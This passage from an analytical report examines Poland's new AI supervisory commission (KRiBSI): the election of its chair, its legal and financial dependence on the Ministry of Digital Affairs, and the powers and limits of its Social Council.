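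By the next day a hearing had been scheduled, but there was only one candidate. Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, identified her as Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the GovTech department at the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

Krzypkowska answered questions in the Senate on 15 September, the day after nominations closed. Rzeczpospolita reported that representatives of civil society organisations asked about the new regulator's independence, support for businesses and the safety of users, including during elections. She was the only candidate, so the hearing could not help anyone choose. Article 28 does not require a hearing, so the next chair might take office without one unless parliament makes hearings mandatory.

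Her background fits the Act's emphasis on technical experience. She studied at Warsaw University of Technology's faculty of mathematics and information science and at the University of Warsaw's faculty of philosophy, then worked at Microsoft. At the ministry she ran the research and innovation department and was responsible for PLLuM, a Polish language model, and for building AI computing centres in Poznań and Kraków. She also co-wrote the government's AI development policy. Article 28 does not prevent a ministry official from moving directly into the chair, even though the Commission's remit covers AI systems used by public bodies.

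The Sejm elected Pamela Krzypkowska as chair on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm powołał Pamelę Krzypkowską na szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). She received more than the 261 votes she would have needed under the three-fifths requirement that Parliament had left out of the Act. The Senate consented on 24 September, so the rule on silence did not apply. That day she stressed that she would be independent of the ministry where she had worked, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026).

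The process took 20 days from the change in the Sejm's rules. This speed helped Poland, which was already late in applying the AI Act, but left other potential candidates little time to find 35 supporters.

At her hearing, Krzypkowska named four priorities: legal certainty, support for institutions that build new technology, education and cooperation. She presented the Commission mainly as a regulator that would help firms use AI safely, and wanted its sandboxes to offer them technical facilities and expertise as well as legal advice. She plans to check early on whether deepfakes are properly labelled, and wants the Commission to respond quickly to AI incidents by explaining which reports are true and which are exaggerated.

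In an interview with Rzeczpospolita published on 30 September, she said she would focus on harms that AI can already cause, such as unfair hiring decisions. She dismissed talk of AI agents taking control as anthropomorphism and said responsibility lies with the people who build them.

As of 2 November, the news on KRiBSI's home page did not mention a competition for deputy chairs. The Social Council still had to be chosen and a panel then assembled, so the first deputy chairs will probably not take office before early 2027.

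## Independence from the ministry and the role of the Social Council

Pamela Krzypkowska left the Ministry of Digital Affairs to chair the Commission, which the ministry houses, staffs and funds. The Polish Act protects the members' freedom to vote on cases as they see fit, but leaves them dependent on the ministry for the staff and money they need to investigate.

### The legal guarantees

The independence clause in Article 19 of the Dziennik Ustaw text is a single sentence and does not expressly forbid ministers from instructing members. Article 25 requires the chair to take steps to ensure that the Commission meets the AI Act's independence requirement. Article 43 extends independence to ministry employees while they carry out tasks delegated by the Commission or its chair.

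The chair and deputies must declare on taking office that they have no conflict of interest. The only outside jobs they may hold are in teaching or research at a university or scientific institute. In the Sejm memorandum, the government defended that exception by arguing that links with academia are especially useful in AI. The chair files a declaration of her assets with the prime minister, and the deputies file theirs with her. Poland's general law on business activity by public officials bars the chair and deputies from working for a company whose case they helped to decide for a year after they leave office.

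The ban in Article 36 on ties to supervised companies also covers the ministry employees and contractors who work for the Commission. Its scope is unclear because it refers to entities supervised by "the Commission and the minister". If supervision by either is enough, members can hardly own shares in any large company, because the AI Act binds any company that uses AI in its business. If the ban requires supervision by both, it covers very few firms. The broad reading fits the ban's purpose better but would place a heavy burden on unpaid nominees.

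Inspectors must also declare that no close relative runs or works for a business the Commission is likely to inspect. The regulators' nominees vote on the fines, but the Act does not require any declaration from them.

The chair answers to the Sejm through her annual report and has no duty to report to the minister. The report must cover the results of inspections, the number of opinions and decisions, and the final court rulings against the Commission. It must also identify risks from AI and the groups most exposed to them, and state what the chair and deputies earn. She must publish the report, so outsiders can check how often the courts overturn the Commission's decisions. The first report is due by 31 March 2027.

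### What the ministry controls

KRiBSI's home page lists its address as ulica Królewska 27 in Warsaw, the same address as on an April 2026 letter from Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji (2026). The minister had until 11 October to set up a unit inside the ministry for the Commission's staff. The ministry employs them under its own employment rules.

The government wrote in the Sejm memorandum that the unit's employees would answer to the Commission's chair, but the Act contains no such rule. It requires only that the ministry's director general, the civil servant who manages its staff, cooperate with the chair on certain personnel matters. If the director general wanted to move an experienced inspector to another department, the chair could object, but the Act does not settle which of them would have the final say.

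The GDPR requires each data protection authority to choose its own staff, who take direction only from that authority, and to have a separate public budget. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for market surveillance authorities in general, so the Polish arrangement probably complies with the Act. But a commission staffed by a ministry would struggle to meet the stricter conditions that Article 74(8) sets for supervising high-risk systems in areas such as policing and border control. This strengthens the data protection office (UODO)'s claim to that role.

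The government's position on independence is inconsistent. It held that the digital affairs minister was not independent enough to supervise the AI market, yet Article 86 of the Polish Act makes the same minister the notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test AI systems. Article 70 of the AI Act requires both market surveillance and notifying authorities to be independent. Either this requirement is looser than the government claimed, or the minister should not be the notifying authority.

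### Money and staff

The salaries of the chair and deputies come from the part of the state budget that the minister manages. The minister cannot cut them, because Article 44 fixes the chair's salary at 8 times the base amount used for civil service pay and the deputies' at 7 times. The Commission has no income of its own. Fines go to the state budget, so the Commission has no financial reason to impose them. The 150-złoty fees for individual opinions go to the ministry.

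Article 126 limits what the state may spend as a result of the Act. The limit is 9.30 million złoty in 2026 and 23.74 million in 2027, rising to 29.68 million in 2035. The total over the ten years is 247.79 million. These sums must also cover the minister's new work as notifying authority.

The Act does not specify how many staff the Commission will have. If each employee cost the state 200,000 złoty a year in pay and contributions, the whole spending limit for 2027 would cover fewer than 120 people, with nothing left for equipment or the leaders' salaries. After 2028 the limit rises by about 3 per cent a year. The number of systems the Commission supervises will almost certainly grow, but if AI specialists' pay rises faster than the limit, it will be able to afford fewer specialists each year.

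Under Article 27, the chair specifies what resources the Commission needs and reviews them every year. If the Commission lacks them, the minister must take action to provide them but is not required to succeed, and only parliament can raise the spending limit. The minister also monitors spending, and if it is at risk of exceeding the limit, the chair must cut costs. The chair could therefore have to cut costs in the same year that she finds the Commission needs more people.

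The chair's best leverage over the ministry is probably the report on KRiBSI's resources that the AI Act requires every two years. She sends it to the European Commission and can use it to state openly that the ministry has provided too little.

### A complaint about the ministry itself

Suppose the ministry runs a chatbot that answers questions about public services, and a user complains that nothing on the page shows it is a machine. The AI Act requires providers to make clear that users are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Commission's members could vote freely on the complaint, but they would depend on the ministry for many of the facts.

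Ministry employees provide the Commission's clerical support, so they would probably handle the complaint first. If the Commission wanted an inspection, Article 50 would require it to authorise an employee of its unit in the ministry, who would then be demanding documents from colleagues. Article 55 lets the Commission seek technical help from bodies that the minister controls or supervises, but one of them might have built the chatbot. Officials from other EU countries could not join the inspection, because they can do so only in certain cross-border cases about high-risk systems.

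The recusal rules might even exclude every inspector from a case against the ministry. Article 50 applies the general code of administrative procedure to inspectors, and the code bars officials from cases in which their superior is a party. This could disqualify the whole unit if the inspectors ultimately answer to the minister, but not if they answer only to the chair. The Act leaves unclear who directs the staff, which matters most in such a case.

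The Commission could avoid the problem by skipping the inspection, which would be the better course in a case against its host. It can open proceedings directly on a complaint and then gather evidence under the general code, which allows it to appoint an outside expert.

Only the Commission's members can decide the case. Four of the seven are nominees whom the ministry neither chooses nor pays, which makes them the most important safeguard of the Commission's independence.

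Krzypkowska might have to withdraw under the code's rules on impartiality if she had worked on the chatbot in her previous job at the ministry. Until she has deputies, her withdrawal would leave four members, one too few to make a decision.

The Commission could order the ministry to correct the chatbot, but its power to fine the ministry is less certain. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined, and the Polish Act has no specific rule on this. Article 104 lets the Commission fine any entity bound by the AI Act, which suggests ministries are included. A fine would have little financial effect on the state as a whole, since the money would move from the ministry to the general budget. The fine could also come out of the same part of the budget that pays for the Commission.

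Article 115 allows ministry staff to act for the Commission, so if the ministry took the Commission to court, one of the ministry's own employees could represent the Commission. The chair can instead hire an outside lawyer.

The greater danger is that the Commission never pursues the complaint, since the user in Gdańsk cannot appeal. UODO, the other fundamental-rights bodies and the Social Council could still ask for proceedings.

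### Critics and the government's answer

The industry chamber PIIT had asked for an authority with its own employees, which would have removed most of these difficulties. The government justified using the ministry on practical grounds, writing in the Sejm memorandum that bodies under the minister employ many IT experts who could help when the Commission's unit lacked the right specialist. It relied on the director general's duty to cooperate and the fixed salaries to protect the Commission's independence.

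The argument about expertise is reasonable for a small new regulator in a country short of specialists, but it does not explain why the ministry must also employ the inspectors. The Commission could have had its own staff and still borrowed experts from the minister's institutes when needed.

Other critics worried more about appointments. Under the October 2024 draft, the prime minister would have appointed the deputy chairs from candidates named by the chair. In *Stanowisko ws. projektu Ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), Centrum Cyfrowe and Fundacja Instrat warned that interest groups might influence the choice and that the posts might go to people close to the chair. They wanted the Social Council to recommend the candidates, or at least give an opinion on them. The government later removed the prime minister from the process, and Parliament gave the Council one of the five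 places on the recruitment panel.

### The Social Council

The Social Council for Artificial Intelligence is the Commission's advisory body. Its 9 to 15 members serve two-year terms and are unpaid apart from travel and hotel costs. They must have knowledge and experience of AI, for example in computing, cybersecurity, data protection, technology law or human rights.

Article 45 of the Dziennik Ustaw text gives the right to nominate candidates to:

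- the local-government co-chair of the joint commission of central and local government
- the Human Rights Commissioner, the Children's Ombudsman, the Patients' Ombudsman and the ombudsman for small and medium-sized firms
- the Chief Labour Inspector
- chambers of commerce in AI, the digital economy, communications, media, finance and IT
- the large trade union organisations that the law recognises as representative, and employers' associations
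- universities and scientific institutions
- registered foundations and associations that work on AI, new technology, human rights, digital education, information security or related subjects, or that manage authors' copyright

The list of nominators is broad, but no group is guaranteed a seat. The Commission could lawfully choose a Council made up mostly of industry candidates, or one with no trade unionists. Whether the Council is representative therefore depends on whom the Commission chooses, although the government argued in the Sejm memorandum that the wide range of nominators would make it representative.

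The Council has four tasks. It gives opinions on matters that the Commission refers to it, and it can issue opinions on its own initiative. It receives requests to open proceedings and passes them to the chair. It can also adopt a resolution stating that the chair or a deputy has broken the rules on conflicts of interest.

The Social Council's opinions do not bind the Commission, which has no duty to consult the Council or reply to it. The opinions appear in the Commission's public information bulletin, so the Council can make a disagreement public. Adopting an opinion takes a majority of all members, not just those present, which means five votes in a Council of nine and eight in a Council of fifteen. Members are unpaid, and those who miss meetings will make it harder for the Council to adopt an opinion.

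The Council's power to request proceedings is more useful. Under Article 58, the Commission "opens" proceedings at the Council's request, which suggests that it must. But the Commission's members still have to pass a resolution, and the Act gives the Council no remedy if they refuse. If the Commission ignored a trade union's complaint, the union could take the matter to the Council, whose request would be harder to ignore.

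The Sejm can remove the chair for a conflict of interest only at the Council's request, and this is the Council's strongest power. It prevents a hostile parliamentary majority from inventing a conflict to remove her, but it also protects a chair with a real conflict if the Council will not act.

The Council has less power over the other members. It can find that a deputy has broken the rules, but the Act does not specify what happens next. Presumably the matter goes to the chair, who appointed the deputy. Article 46 does not mention the regulators' nominees, although Article 36 applies to them too.

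### The Commission's control over the Council

The Commission chooses the Council's members and decides every two years whether to reappoint them. It also appoints the Council's head and deputy head, each from two candidates the Council proposes. It can dismiss either of them from the post, and the Act does not limit the grounds for doing so. The ministry provides the Council's administrative support.

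The Commission can dismiss an ordinary member of the Social Council for breaching secrecy, for public activity incompatible with the Council's work or for actions that might cause a conflict of interest. It then picks the replacement from the remaining candidates. A member who publicly revealed evidence against the chair could lose the seat for breaching secrecy, and the Act provides no specific appeal against dismissal.

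The Commission also adopts the Council's rules of procedure, although the Council has to propose them. The Act sets a voting threshold only for the Council's opinions and positions, so the Commission will approve the rules under which the Council decides whether to seek the removal of the Commission's own chair.

All these powers belong to the Commission as a whole, and the chair has only one vote. The first Council should be fairly independent of her because the Commission must choose it before she can appoint deputies, while the regulators' nominees hold four of the five votes. When the first Council's term ends in 2028, the chair will probably have two deputies voting beside her. The nominees will still have a majority if they all attend, but a Council that has investigated the chair may find it harder to win another term.

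A safer design would have let some of the nominating institutions appoint members directly. If the Human Rights Commissioner and the trade unions each had a guaranteed seat, for example, the Commission could not choose everyone who can seek its chair's removal.

PIIT objected that the Council could not replace real social dialogue. The final text largely supports this objection. Organisations can propose people but are not guaranteed a seat, and the Commission sets the deadlines for the opinions it requests and can disregard them. The Council's other powers let it challenge the Commission in particular cases, but do not give businesses or workers a regular part in shaping policy.

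As of 2 November 2026, KRiBSI's home page carried the call for candidates but no names of members. Until the Council is in place, nobody can ask the Sejm to remove the chair for a conflict of interest.
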